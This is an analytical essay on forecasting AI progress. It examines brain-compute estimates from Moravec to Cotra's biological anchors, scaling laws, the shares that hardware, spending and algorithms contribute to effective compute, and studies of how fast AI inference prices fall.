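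Experts may have social reasons to be cautious. Someone who predicts an 80% fall in cost within ten years risks being "laughed out of the room", a researcher named Gambhir told Quartz, even though the cost of solar power had already fallen that fast.

Chips have one of the longest records of any technology, and forecasts based on that record have sometimes been accurate. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, describes a study that fitted an exponential to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the counts from the next four years fell within its predicted range. But four years is a short test, and it covered only the number of transistors on a chip, which kept growing while the cost per transistor fell more slowly than before.

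Critics reply that people choose the curve after seeing the data. Moore's law is famous because it lasted, and most of the 1960s trends that didn't last are forgotten. Frase (2011), in *The Perils of Extrapolation*, adds that many technologies follow an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, whose early part looks like an exponential. A forecaster with only the early data cannot tell which curve the technology is following.

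Frase's example is travel speed, which he borrows from the novelist Charles Stross. In the 1950s it seemed obvious that vehicles would keep getting faster. Test pilots first passed twice the speed of sound in 1953 and three times in 1956, according to Invention & Technology's *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier*. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds that the official record rose by 16 miles an hour a year before 1956 and by 129 afterwards. General Aviation News reported in 2016 that the record of 2,194 miles an hour, set by a US Air Force crew in 1976, still stood. Had it kept rising by 129 miles an hour a year, it would have passed 7,000 by 2016. The Technium reproduces a chart by the head of Virgin Galactic in which vehicles would reach the speed of light by 2060 if they returned to the old exponential trend.

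Farmer and Lafond's tests cover cost, not performance, so travel speed does not directly contradict them. But computing had a similar stall in clock rates. A forecaster who extrapolated operations per dollar would have been roughly right, but one who extrapolated clock rates would have been wrong, and the choice between the two measures was partly luck.

Forecasters can just as easily see an S-curve too early. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's data in February and put the point where growth starts to slow at June 2025, though it said a plateau was not certain. Such a sigmoid is at half its final height at that point, so the fit implied that task lengths could at most double from their mid-2025 level. METR had measured a task length of about one hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it reported up to 27 hours, on newer and harder tasks, with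 a doubling every 3.6 months.

### From the price of computing to something else

Even if the price of computing keeps falling exponentially, a forecaster has to choose among the doubling times that researchers have measured for GPUs and AI chips.

| Doubling time | Gain in 10 years | Gain in 20 years | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | 59× | 3,500× | 17 years |
| 2.5 years | 16× | 256× | 25 years |
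| 3 years | 10× | 102× | 30 years |

The back-tests show that a technology's past cost is a fair guide to its future cost, but they don't show that the cost of computing is a guide to anything else. Forecasting when a kind of work will be automated also requires a rule for how much computing the work needs and whether computing is all it needs. No one has back-tested such a rule on dozens of cases.

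Errors in the two rules multiply. If the price forecast is wrong by a factor of 3 and the estimate of the computing required is wrong by a factor of 10, the projected cost of the work can be wrong by a factor of 30. If the errors are independent, they will sometimes offset each other, and the typical combined error is about 13-fold.

In practice, most of the uncertainty comes from the second rule, so better data on chip prices would do almost nothing to narrow the range of forecast dates. If the estimated price of computing is off by a factor of 3, the forecast date moves by about three years if performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, and by about five if it doubles every three. The estimates of the brain's computing power that Grace used run from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations a second, a difference of 23 doublings, or 40 to 70 years at those rates.

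The price of solar modules fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013, and Farmer and Lafond forecast it to 2030. They did not forecast the full cost of solar electricity, because that also depends on installation, interest rates, sunshine and eventually storage, and they lacked consistent records for the rest of the system. If modules make up half the cost of a solar plant and nothing else gets cheaper, free modules would only halve the plant's cost.

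A forecaster can predict how much solar power people will use from the record of past use, instead of deriving it from prices. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, fit S-curves to the spread of technologies and test how accurate the forecasts are. They give a 90% probability that solar will supply between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours a year in 2050. The top of that range is 16 times the bottom, even though people have metered solar power for decades. Forecasting automation this way would require a long and consistent record of how much work machines have taken over.

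## How computing power relates to ability

Researchers have looked for a rule linking computing power to ability in two ways. Some estimate how much computing the human brain does and assume that machines will match people once they have as much. Others measure how much better programs became at a job as their computers got faster.

### Moravec's retina

Moravec began with the retina because he could compare its work with programs he knew how to write. About a million nerve fibres leave the eye, each reporting edges or movement in one patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

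100 instructions × 1,000,000 patches × 10 images a second = 1 billion instructions a second

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. (Conversions into FLOP/s vary because an instruction and a floating-point operation are different units.) *Robot Predictions Evolution* shows how uncertain this estimate was. Moravec's first estimate, from the 1970s, was 10¹². In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³, and he later got 10¹⁴ by using volume instead.

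Moravec's evidence that ability follows hardware came from his own field. A computer doing a million instructions a second could track a white line, one doing 100 million could follow a road, and he expected 10 billion to be enough to find objects in clutter. He wrote that AI programs ran at about a million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990 because research groups bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones, and he blamed this for AI's slow progress. Once the computing available to each program began doubling every year, machines started to read text and recognise speech.

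Moravec also checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions a second, or 1/30 of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply 1/30 of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate measurement of that fraction, so almost any result would have passed the check.

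Supercomputers reached the speed Moravec forecast earlier than he expected, but human-level AI did not follow. His 1988 book predicted human-level AI around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach 10¹³ operations a second, according to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher. Yudkowsky says they reached it in 2008, but by Moravec's own account several had passed that speed by 2004, including one at Virginia Tech that cost about $6 million.

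The second forecast, from 1998, was that a $1,000 computer would reach 10¹⁴ instructions a second in the 2020s. A V100 GPU cost about $10,000 in 2020 and could perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, according to Joseph Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). If performance per dollar has since risen 41 to 49% a year, the same speed cost roughly $900 to $1,300 in 2026. That is remarkably close for a forecast made 28 years earlier, though these prices cover only the chip and assume it runs at its peak speed.

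Moravec's forecast was less accurate about ability, because a computer powerful enough to run a mind still needs the mind to be developed. By late 2026, AI models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day, but this ability came from training runs of the kind that passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Moravec's $1,000 computer would need about 32,000 years to complete a training run of that size. He partly foresaw this problem, since he expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, and then to copy the result. Even a computer that powerful would need about 32 years.

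He also thought AI would have to wait for cheap machines, since nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to create one artificial human when millions of people were already available. AI companies now spend far more than that on a single model, because they can run as many copies of it as they have chips for.

### Kurzweil's dates

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil (2005) put the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 100 times Moravec's estimate. He predicted that this much computing would cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037. That 100,000-fold fall in 14 years would mean the price halves every ten months. Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil It Will Be Everything* gives an earlier date, 2020, for the $1,000 machine.

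Kurzweil expected machines to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge in a typed conversation could not tell them from people. His best-known prediction is a "singularity" in 2045, when technical progress becomes too fast for unaided people to follow. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the reasoning behind the 2045 date. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second, and the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing. One year's purchases would then supply 10²⁶ calculations a second, Kurzweil's figure for all human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, that much computing power would cost $1,000.

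The hardware forecast failed. At the V100-based prices above, 10¹⁶ operations a second cost around $100,000 in 2026, about 100 times the $1,000 he forecast for 2023. If performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, the price would fall to $1,000 around 2037, when he expected it to be one cent. The gap is smaller if 4-bit operations count, since one Nvidia B300 does 1.4 × 10¹⁶ of them a second, but that chip costs tens of thousands of dollars.

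Kurzweil's 2029 date for conversation has not passed yet, and it looks much more plausible than it did in 2005. This is a problem for his argument, because he derived the ability from hardware that did not arrive. Moravec's forecast of the hardware price was nearly right and Kurzweil's was off by a factor of 100, yet both were forecasting the same progress in AI.

### How much computing the brain does

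Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating how much computing power would be enough to do what the brain does.

| Method | Calculation | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second cross the synapses (the connections between neurons), at 1 to 100 FLOP each | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
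| Retina, using Moravec's figure | 10⁹, scaled up by 10³ to 10⁶ | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Retina, using neural networks that predict its output | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴, scaled up by the same factors | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Visual cortex, using image classifiers | 10¹⁰, adjusted for the cortex's other work and for human-level accuracy | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Physical limit | What an ideal conventional computer could do with the brain's 20 watts | 7 × 10²¹ |

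Carlsmith gives most weight to the first row. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ at under 10%. The two retina rows differ mainly because Moravec counted only edges and movement, while a real retina also adapts to changing light and anticipates motion. But the neural networks may do far more arithmetic than the job needs.

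The range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ covers about 13 doublings, or 23 years at 1.7 years per doubling. Carlsmith cautions that his estimate is of how much computing power would be enough to match the human brain, and that a better design might need less. He also warns that having the hardware would not mean knowing how to create the software.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, tried to include that missing step. In a 2020 report, she asked when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI". Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI* defines this as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future". Training uses computing power and data to produce software that nobody knows how to write by hand, so the cost of training at least partly measures how hard the software is to create.

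Cotra's anchors were biological guesses about the size of the training run. One was the computing a human brain does while growing up. Another counted all the computing done by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, which comes to more than 10⁴⁰ operations, mostly in nematode worms. A third used the amount of information in the human genome. The rest imagined a neural network about as large as the brain and asked how much data it would need:

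training compute = FLOP/s to run the model × seconds per example × number of examples

Training compute is the product of the model's FLOP/s, the horizon, and the number of training examples. The horizon is the time that must pass before the model gets feedback on its performance. Using round numbers of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 10 trillion examples, training takes 10²⁸ FLOP if each example lasts a second, about 10³³ if each lasts a day, and about 3 × 10³⁵ if each lasts a year. Cotra spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and left 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low.

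She then estimated when developers would reach each total, given falling hardware prices, rising budgets and better algorithms. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), she put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022 she moved her median forecast to 2040.

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, used a 2025 review by John Crox to compare the assumptions with what happened. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, came close on hardware prices and spending. Their large mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed better methods would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years, an efficiency gain of about 30% a year. Crox, using Epoch AI's figures, put the gain at 200% a year.

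Cotra's main source was a study of six image-recognition models, in which the computing needed for the same performance halved every 16 months, so efficiency rose 68% a year. She assumed slower progress because researchers can improve a narrow, well-defined test faster than a broad ability, and said she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other part of her model. Progress at the frontier turned out to be faster than on the old test, where researchers had already found the easy improvements.

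| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. Alexander puts the gap between the models of 2020 and the anchors at about 12 orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6× a year would close that gap in 22 years, and growth of 10.7× a year would close it in under 12. Cotra's median was even later because her model did not let spending outgrow the economy indefinitely. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, the date moved to 2030.

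The hardware part of Cotra's forecast has held up very well. No AI had met the definition of transformative by December 2026, so it is too early to judge the forecast's median date of 2052, but AI has advanced much faster than that date implied. By 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, had pointed out that the forecast's model treated the pace of algorithmic progress as one known number, which made its range of dates too narrow.

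### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected all forecasts of human-level AI based on the brain's computing power, from Moravec's to Cotra's. He argued that the date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing the job takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but in his view they can't infer the other two from the brain, because evolution and engineers use computing so differently that the amount one needed is no guide to the amount the other will need.

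Yudkowsky compares computing power to energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts, because people know how differently brains and chips use power. He thinks they would also see the mistake in predicting it from computing power if they knew how human or artificial minds use computation.

He also expected most of the errors to be overestimates. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to finish a quick act of perception in about 100 successive steps, which it manages by using billions of neurons at once. A chip can do a billion steps in a row. Fast serial hardware can imitate slow parallel hardware, but slow parallel hardware generally can't imitate fast serial hardware, so a chip should need far fewer operations for some tasks. Accumulating knowledge also keeps reducing the computation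 required. A median set at the amount of computation evolution needed is therefore too high, even if the range around it is wide.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites a test suggesting that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a 100-megahertz personal computer from 1994. Such a machine does at most about 100 million instructions a second, while Deep Blue did the equivalent of 3 trillion. These figures imply that better programming cut the computing power needed at least 30,000-fold. Moravec's check against Deep Blue therefore reflected the state of chess programming in 1997 more than the computing power that chess requires.

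In *"Biological Anchors" Is About Bounding, Not Pinpointing, AI Timelines*, Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that critics had misread the purpose of the method. He treats Cotra's numbers as limits. He argues that by the time developers can afford to create human-level AI by brute force, someone will probably have done so or found a cheaper way. On this reading, overestimating the computing power required doesn't undermine the method, because the true date can only be earlier.

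The reply works only if brute force would succeed at that scale, which Yudkowsky also doubted. He suspected that the GPT design behind OpenAI's models would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Models descended from that design have since improved far beyond GPT-3, though not through scale alone, because developers also added new kinds of training.

The main dispute now is how much those additions matter. Alexander argues that Yudkowsky expected a change of method that no trend in effective compute could capture, and that no such change has come. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that test-time compute, the extra computing a model uses to work out an answer, was such a change. It cites estimates that GPT-5 took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, only 2.5 times as much as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. A reader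 commented that test-time compute soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace larger training runs for long.

Yudkowsky was right about the biological anchors. According to Alexander, the forecast barely changes if one keeps only a single middling anchor, while the growth rate of effective compute, which does not depend on biology, moved the date by decades. Yudkowsky also thought that nobody could usefully graph the growth of knowledge, but researchers have since measured a fair part of it as algorithmic progress.

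### What more computing has bought

Instead of guessing at a threshold, Thompson and colleagues collected records of how performance changed as computing grew in five fields. For each one they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power:

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing)

The slope b is the gain from ten times as much computing.

| Field | Gain from 10× computing | Share of variation explained | Growth in computing per year | Data points for the gain |
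|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 38% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 95% | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 days ahead | error falls 0.33°F | 94% | 51% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 145% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 70% | 33 |

(Elo is the rating system of competitive chess and Go. For temperature forecasts up to seven days ahead, the share explained falls to as little as 73%.)

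Multiplying the slope by the yearly growth in computing power gives the expected yearly progress. US temperature forecasters increased their computing power by about 0.18 orders of magnitude a year between 1972 and 2017. At 0.33°F per order of magnitude, their error should have fallen by 2.7°F over that period. It actually fell by 2.8°F, from 5.8°F to 3.0°F.

The reason for the logarithm is easiest to see in chess. If each player has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means a million. Each further move multiplies the work by ten. In weather forecasting, models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the length, width and height of the blocks takes eight times as much computing.

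Steady progress therefore requires computing to grow exponentially. If a chess team has a fixed budget and no new ideas, its program gains about 43 Elo points a year when performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, and 24 when it doubles every three years. However, Thompson and colleagues found long periods in all five fields when spending on computing rose by orders of magnitude, which suggests that cheaper chips alone did not provide the growth that users wanted.

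The shares "explained" by computing in the table also include some of the effect of better methods, because programs and computers improved over the same decades and the line was fitted to computing alone. This effect can be large, as in chess, where computing explains 88% of the variation even though better programming cut the computing needed by a factor of 30,000. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their shares implicitly include the algorithms needed to use the extra computing. They have good evidence that computing causes some of the improvement, because weather agencies test whether a longer calculation gives a better forecast before they buy a faster machine. However, those tests do not establish how much of the historical gain computing caused.

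The results for protein folding and oil exploration rest on little data. Of about 200 papers on protein folding, only five gave enough information to estimate the computing used. The oil result comes only from BP, because the other three companies had too few data points or implausible records. BP's computing grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, that growth would raise its drilling success rate by about 230 points. This figure makes sense only if we assume that, with the same computing, the success rate would have fallen by 14 points every year.

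The shape of the curve also depends on the scale used to measure ability. Elo ratings are logarithmic, and a player with a 242-point lead is expected to score about four times as much as the opponent. Ten times the computing therefore adds a constant number of Elo points but multiplies that ratio by four, and an employer might care more about the ratio. The same doubt applies to Altman's proposal that intelligence is the logarithm of resources. The curve alone does not show whether the returns are small, because that depends on how much a point of ability is worth.

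### From prediction error to tasks

Language models have the best-measured curves of all. They learn by predicting the next token of a text, and developers track their error with a number known as the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls as a power of training compute, as long as the model and its data grow along with it:

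loss = k × (training compute)^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing reduces the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing. Such relationships are called scaling laws. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind added a constant to the formula because even a perfect model could not guess every word. The loss therefore levels off above zero. The relationship between computing and performance has the same shape in chess and weather forecasting. Alexander judged in 2026 that the scaling laws had mostly held.

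A developer can use such a curve to predict the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. The model's abilities are harder to predict, partly because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a digit that completes a calculation. A model that goes from guessing among ten digits to always being right has learned arithmetic, but its average loss falls by only 0.0002, which is too little to notice on a chart of the overall loss.

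Long tasks add a second difficulty, because small errors accumulate. If a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 0.6% of such tasks. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. Steady improvement at each step can therefore look like a sudden leap in the number of tasks finished. Someone who knew the number of steps and the error rate could predict the leap, but real work rarely divides neatly into steps, and workers can correct their mistakes. A model that is right 99% of the time and corrects half its errors finishes 61% of the tasks instead of 37%.

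The loss also describes only the first stage of training. Developers then train the model further by rewarding successful answers, and they let it use more computing power on each problem. Both methods can make a model far more useful without changing its position on the original curve.

Progress in chess was easier to forecast than job automation because people and machines were rated on the same scale. Deep Blue's designers expected about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed, and they knew Kasparov's rating, so they could estimate how fast a machine they needed. No one has identified the loss at which a model can do an accountant's job. Finding it requires testing models on an accountant's tasks.

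## How much of AI's progress comes from cheaper hardware

The effective compute behind a new AI model grows when hardware gets cheaper, when developers spend more, and when they find better methods. In recent years, cheaper hardware has contributed the least. Forecasts based on the price of computing therefore also depend heavily on budgets and research, which have their own limits.

### Splitting the growth of effective compute

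The effective compute of a training run is a product:

effective compute = operations per dollar × dollars spent × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency compares new methods with old ones. If a run of 10²⁵ FLOP now gives a result that took 10²⁶ FLOP in the base year, efficiency has risen tenfold. On a logarithmic scale, the share of growth that comes from hardware is

ln(growth in operations per dollar) / ln(growth in effective compute)

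If operations per dollar grow 40% a year and training compute grows 400%, cheaper hardware supplies about a fifth of the growth in compute. Growth of 400% is a fivefold increase, so hardware's share is ln 1.4 / ln 5, or 0.21. Dividing 40% by 400% would wrongly give a tenth.

The table uses growth of 1.4 times a year for hardware, along with Epoch AI's estimates for training budgets and algorithms.

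| Source | Growth per year | Share of training compute growth | Share of effective compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance | 1.4× | 21% | 12.5% |
| Spending | 3.5× | 79% | 46.6% |
| Algorithmic progress | 3.0× | not included | 40.9% |
| All together | 14.7× | 4.9× a year without algorithms | 100% |

Cheaper hardware supplies about an eighth of the growth in effective compute, though the exact share depends on the estimates used. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips grows by 36% to 66% a year, which would account for 19% to 31% of a fivefold yearly rise in training compute. Effective compute also includes algorithmic progress, which is harder to measure. If algorithmic progress were twofold a year, hardware would supply 15% of the growth in effective compute, and if it were fivefold, 11%.

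Small models provide a rough check on how much hardware contributes. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the frontier. In a year, hardware progress increases the computing a dollar buys by 40 or 50%, which is far too little to bring a leading model's abilities to a home computer. Most of the small models' gains must therefore have come from better methods and data.

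### When budgets stop multiplying

Spending is the largest of the three factors and the one that most clearly cannot keep growing at its present rate. A training budget of $1 billion that grows 3.5-fold a year would reach $43 billion after three years, $525 billion after five, and more than the world's annual economic output after ten.

Developers can pay for larger runs with revenue or investors' money. In November 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that the offering could be the biggest ever. To sustain the trend, a company that raised a record sum one year would need 3.5 times as much the next. Revenue could grow that fast for a while if AI took over enough paid work. To the extent that a forecast of automation based on training compute relies on this revenue,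 it already assumes that some automation will happen and pay for the chips.

Electricity is another limit. Suppose a developer does a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days on Nvidia B300 chips running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. The run needs about 130,000 chips, which draw 140 megawatts, not counting cooling. If training compute grows fivefold a year and chips do 1.5 times as much work per watt each year, power demand grows 3.3-fold a year. After three years, the largest run would need about 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The economist Brad DeLong, in *"Agentic AI" Is a Bonfire of the Tokens*, lists power grids, the capacity of chip factories, and companies' profits and losses among the brakes on AI.

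When budgets stop growing, training compute can grow only through cheaper hardware. How much this slows the growth of effective compute depends on whether algorithms keep improving.

| Scenario | Spending | Algorithms | Effective compute | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rates | 3.5× | 3.0× | 14.7× | 2.6 years |
| Budgets grow half as fast on a log scale | 1.9× | 3.0× | 7.9× | 3.4 years |
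| Flat budgets | 1.0× | 3.0× | 4.2× | 4.8 years |
| Flat budgets, and algorithms slow in proportion to training compute | 1.0× | 1.3× | 1.8× | 12 years |
| Flat budgets and no new algorithms | 1.0× | 1.0× | 1.4× | 21 years |

All five scenarios assume that hardware improves 1.4-fold a year. The third and fourth differ only in whether researchers can keep finding better methods without using ever-larger computers. A 1,000-fold gain takes under five years if they can and 12 years if they can't, and better data on chip prices could not show which assumption is correct.

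### The price of a given score

The price of running a finished model also depends on hardware and algorithms, but the third factor is the seller's margin instead of the training budget. Gundlach and colleagues measured how fast this price fell, using what they believe is the largest dataset of its kind. Their three tests were GPQA Diamond (PhD-level multiple-choice science questions), a mock version of the AIME (a mathematics competition), and SWE-bench Verified (software engineering).

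The researchers took prices from Internet Archive copies of the website Artificial Analysis, saved between April 2024 and November 2025. For each model, they multiplied the lowest available price per token by the number of tokens Epoch AI recorded the model using on the test. They added a new data point whenever a model's price changed. This gave 138 data points for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, but only 21 for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified.

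They then fitted this equation to each test:

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ × time

The second term accounts for better models costing more. It uses the odds of a right answer because scores cannot pass 100% and, between the extremes, the logarithm of the odds rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing. β₂ is then the yearly change in the natural logarithm of price at a fixed score. On GPQA Diamond it was about −1.67, so prices fell by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

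The main results use only "best-value" models, which no earlier model beat on both price and score. The table also gives results for all models and for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| Test and models | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, best value | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× | 53 |
| GPQA Diamond, best value, open-weight | 4.6× | 2.2× to 9.6× | 35 |
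| GPQA Diamond, all | 3.8× | 2.1× to 6.8× | 135 |
| GPQA Diamond, all open-weight | 1.2× | 0.6× to 2.4× | 72 |
| AIME, best value | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× | 42 |
| AIME, best value, open-weight | 4.7× | 1.9× to 11.3× | 30 |
| AIME, all | 7.0× | 3.7× to 13.2× | 109 |
| AIME, all open-weight | 2.7× | 1.4× to 5.2× | 55 |
| SWE-bench Verified, best value | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× | 13 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the best-value results as prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The evidence for software engineering is weak because its interval starts below 1, which means prices may have risen.

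The estimate that algorithms contribute a factor of about 3 a year comes from the prices of open-weight models. Any company can host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the computing. The prices of the best-value open models fell 4.6-fold a year on one test and 4.7-fold on the other. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 1.43 a year, and dividing by that leaves 3.2 and 3.3 for algorithms.

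The factor of 1.43 comes from assuming that hardware costs fall 30% a year. But the cited Epoch AI page is titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, which implies a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 raises the contribution of algorithms to about 3.6, and using Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49 lowers it to 3.1. The conclusion holds with either figure.

They estimated the effect of competition by dividing the price fall for closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, by the fall for open ones. Their tables have no separate rate for closed models, so the split below uses the rate for best-value models of all kinds. The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale.

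| Source | GPQA Diamond | Share | AIME | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking margins | 1.15× | 9% | 2.5× | 37% |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43× | 21% | 1.43× | 15% |
| Algorithms | 3.2× | 70% | 3.3× | 48% |

Hardware's share would be lower still if memory bandwidth limited the models' speed most of the time. The memory bandwidth a dollar buys has grown only 7.8% a year, which would account for 3 to 5% of these price falls, leaving a larger share to algorithms.

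"Algorithms" here means everything left after accounting for the other two factors. It includes better training data, distillation (training a small model on a large one's answers), and mixtures of experts, which use only part of the model for each token. The result also depends on which models are counted. Across all open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, prices fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware progress alone should have produced. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were optimising for speed or for other abilities. That is plausible, and a buyer looking for the best deal can ignore those models. But the factor of 3 describes progress only among the best-value models.

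### Why price estimates range from 1.1-fold to 900-fold

In *The plunging price of thought*, published by Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimated a faster fall in price of 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year, since 2023. This is an average over five tests of mathematics, science and games. For each score, Roodman found the cheapest model that could reach it at a given date, counting all the tokens the model used.

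The most striking example is the GPQA Diamond benchmark. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 could score 75% in January 2025 for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. (The scale counts guessing as zero, so 75% means answering 81.25% of the questions correctly.) The price fell roughly 80-fold a year, far faster than average, because the score was close to the best available when the comparison began.

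The price of reaching a given score falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year, and 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year, two years later. Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. An average rate therefore depends on how many new and difficult scores it includes.

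| Estimate | What it tracks | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2025) | price per token at a fixed score, six tests | 9× to 900× |
| Roodman | cheapest way to reach a score, five tests | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | best-value models, price per test | 5× to 10× |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | posted prices across the market | 1.7× |
| Zhu, same model over time | posted prices across the market | 1.1× |

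Epoch AI's 2025 estimate was so high partly because it tracked the price per token. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, so they use many more tokens per question. If the price per token falls tenfold but a new model uses five times as many tokens, the cost of an answer falls only by half.

The last two rows come from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026), which applies the methods of official price statistics to 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. When the same models are followed over time, as statistical agencies do for software, prices fall about 10% a year, but this method misses nearly all the benefit of switching to better models. After adjusting for quality, the estimated fall was 2.1-fold a year in the paper's September version and 1.7-fold in a November revision. These rates are lower than Roodman's, probably largely because Zhu's data cover the whole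 market, while Roodman assumes a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. Zhu did not establish that the price of a completed task has fallen.

The measured fall in price also depends on the test. In Roodman and Bye's data, prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for game puzzles. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, barely changed for about a year and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, so a study that ended that spring would have missed the drop.

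Developers may also train models specifically for well-known tests, which makes ability look cheaper than it is. When Zhu excluded tests that showed signs of this contamination, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the yearly price trend moved by 0.49 on a natural-log scale, a factor of 1.6. This can happen because a price index depends on the measured distances between models, which can change without affecting their order.

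None of these estimates measures what it costs companies to supply the answers. A company with a new model can charge extra until competitors catch up, which makes the price later fall more steeply than the cost. Prices can also be below cost. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, noted that investors were covering large losses at AI companies and so subsidising users.

Roodman's comparison with computing suggests that chips account for little of the fall in the price of a given score. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the report puts the historical decline in the price of computing at 1.51-fold a year between 1940 and 2001. The price of a given score has fallen 13-fold a year, which is about six times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Recent AI chips have improved 1.49-fold a year, almost the same as the historical rate, so hardware would account for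 about 16% of the fall on that scale.

### The rising cost of the best models

Customers who always want the best model have paid more each year. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This can happen even as the price of inference falls. In their example, inference becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, so the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one.

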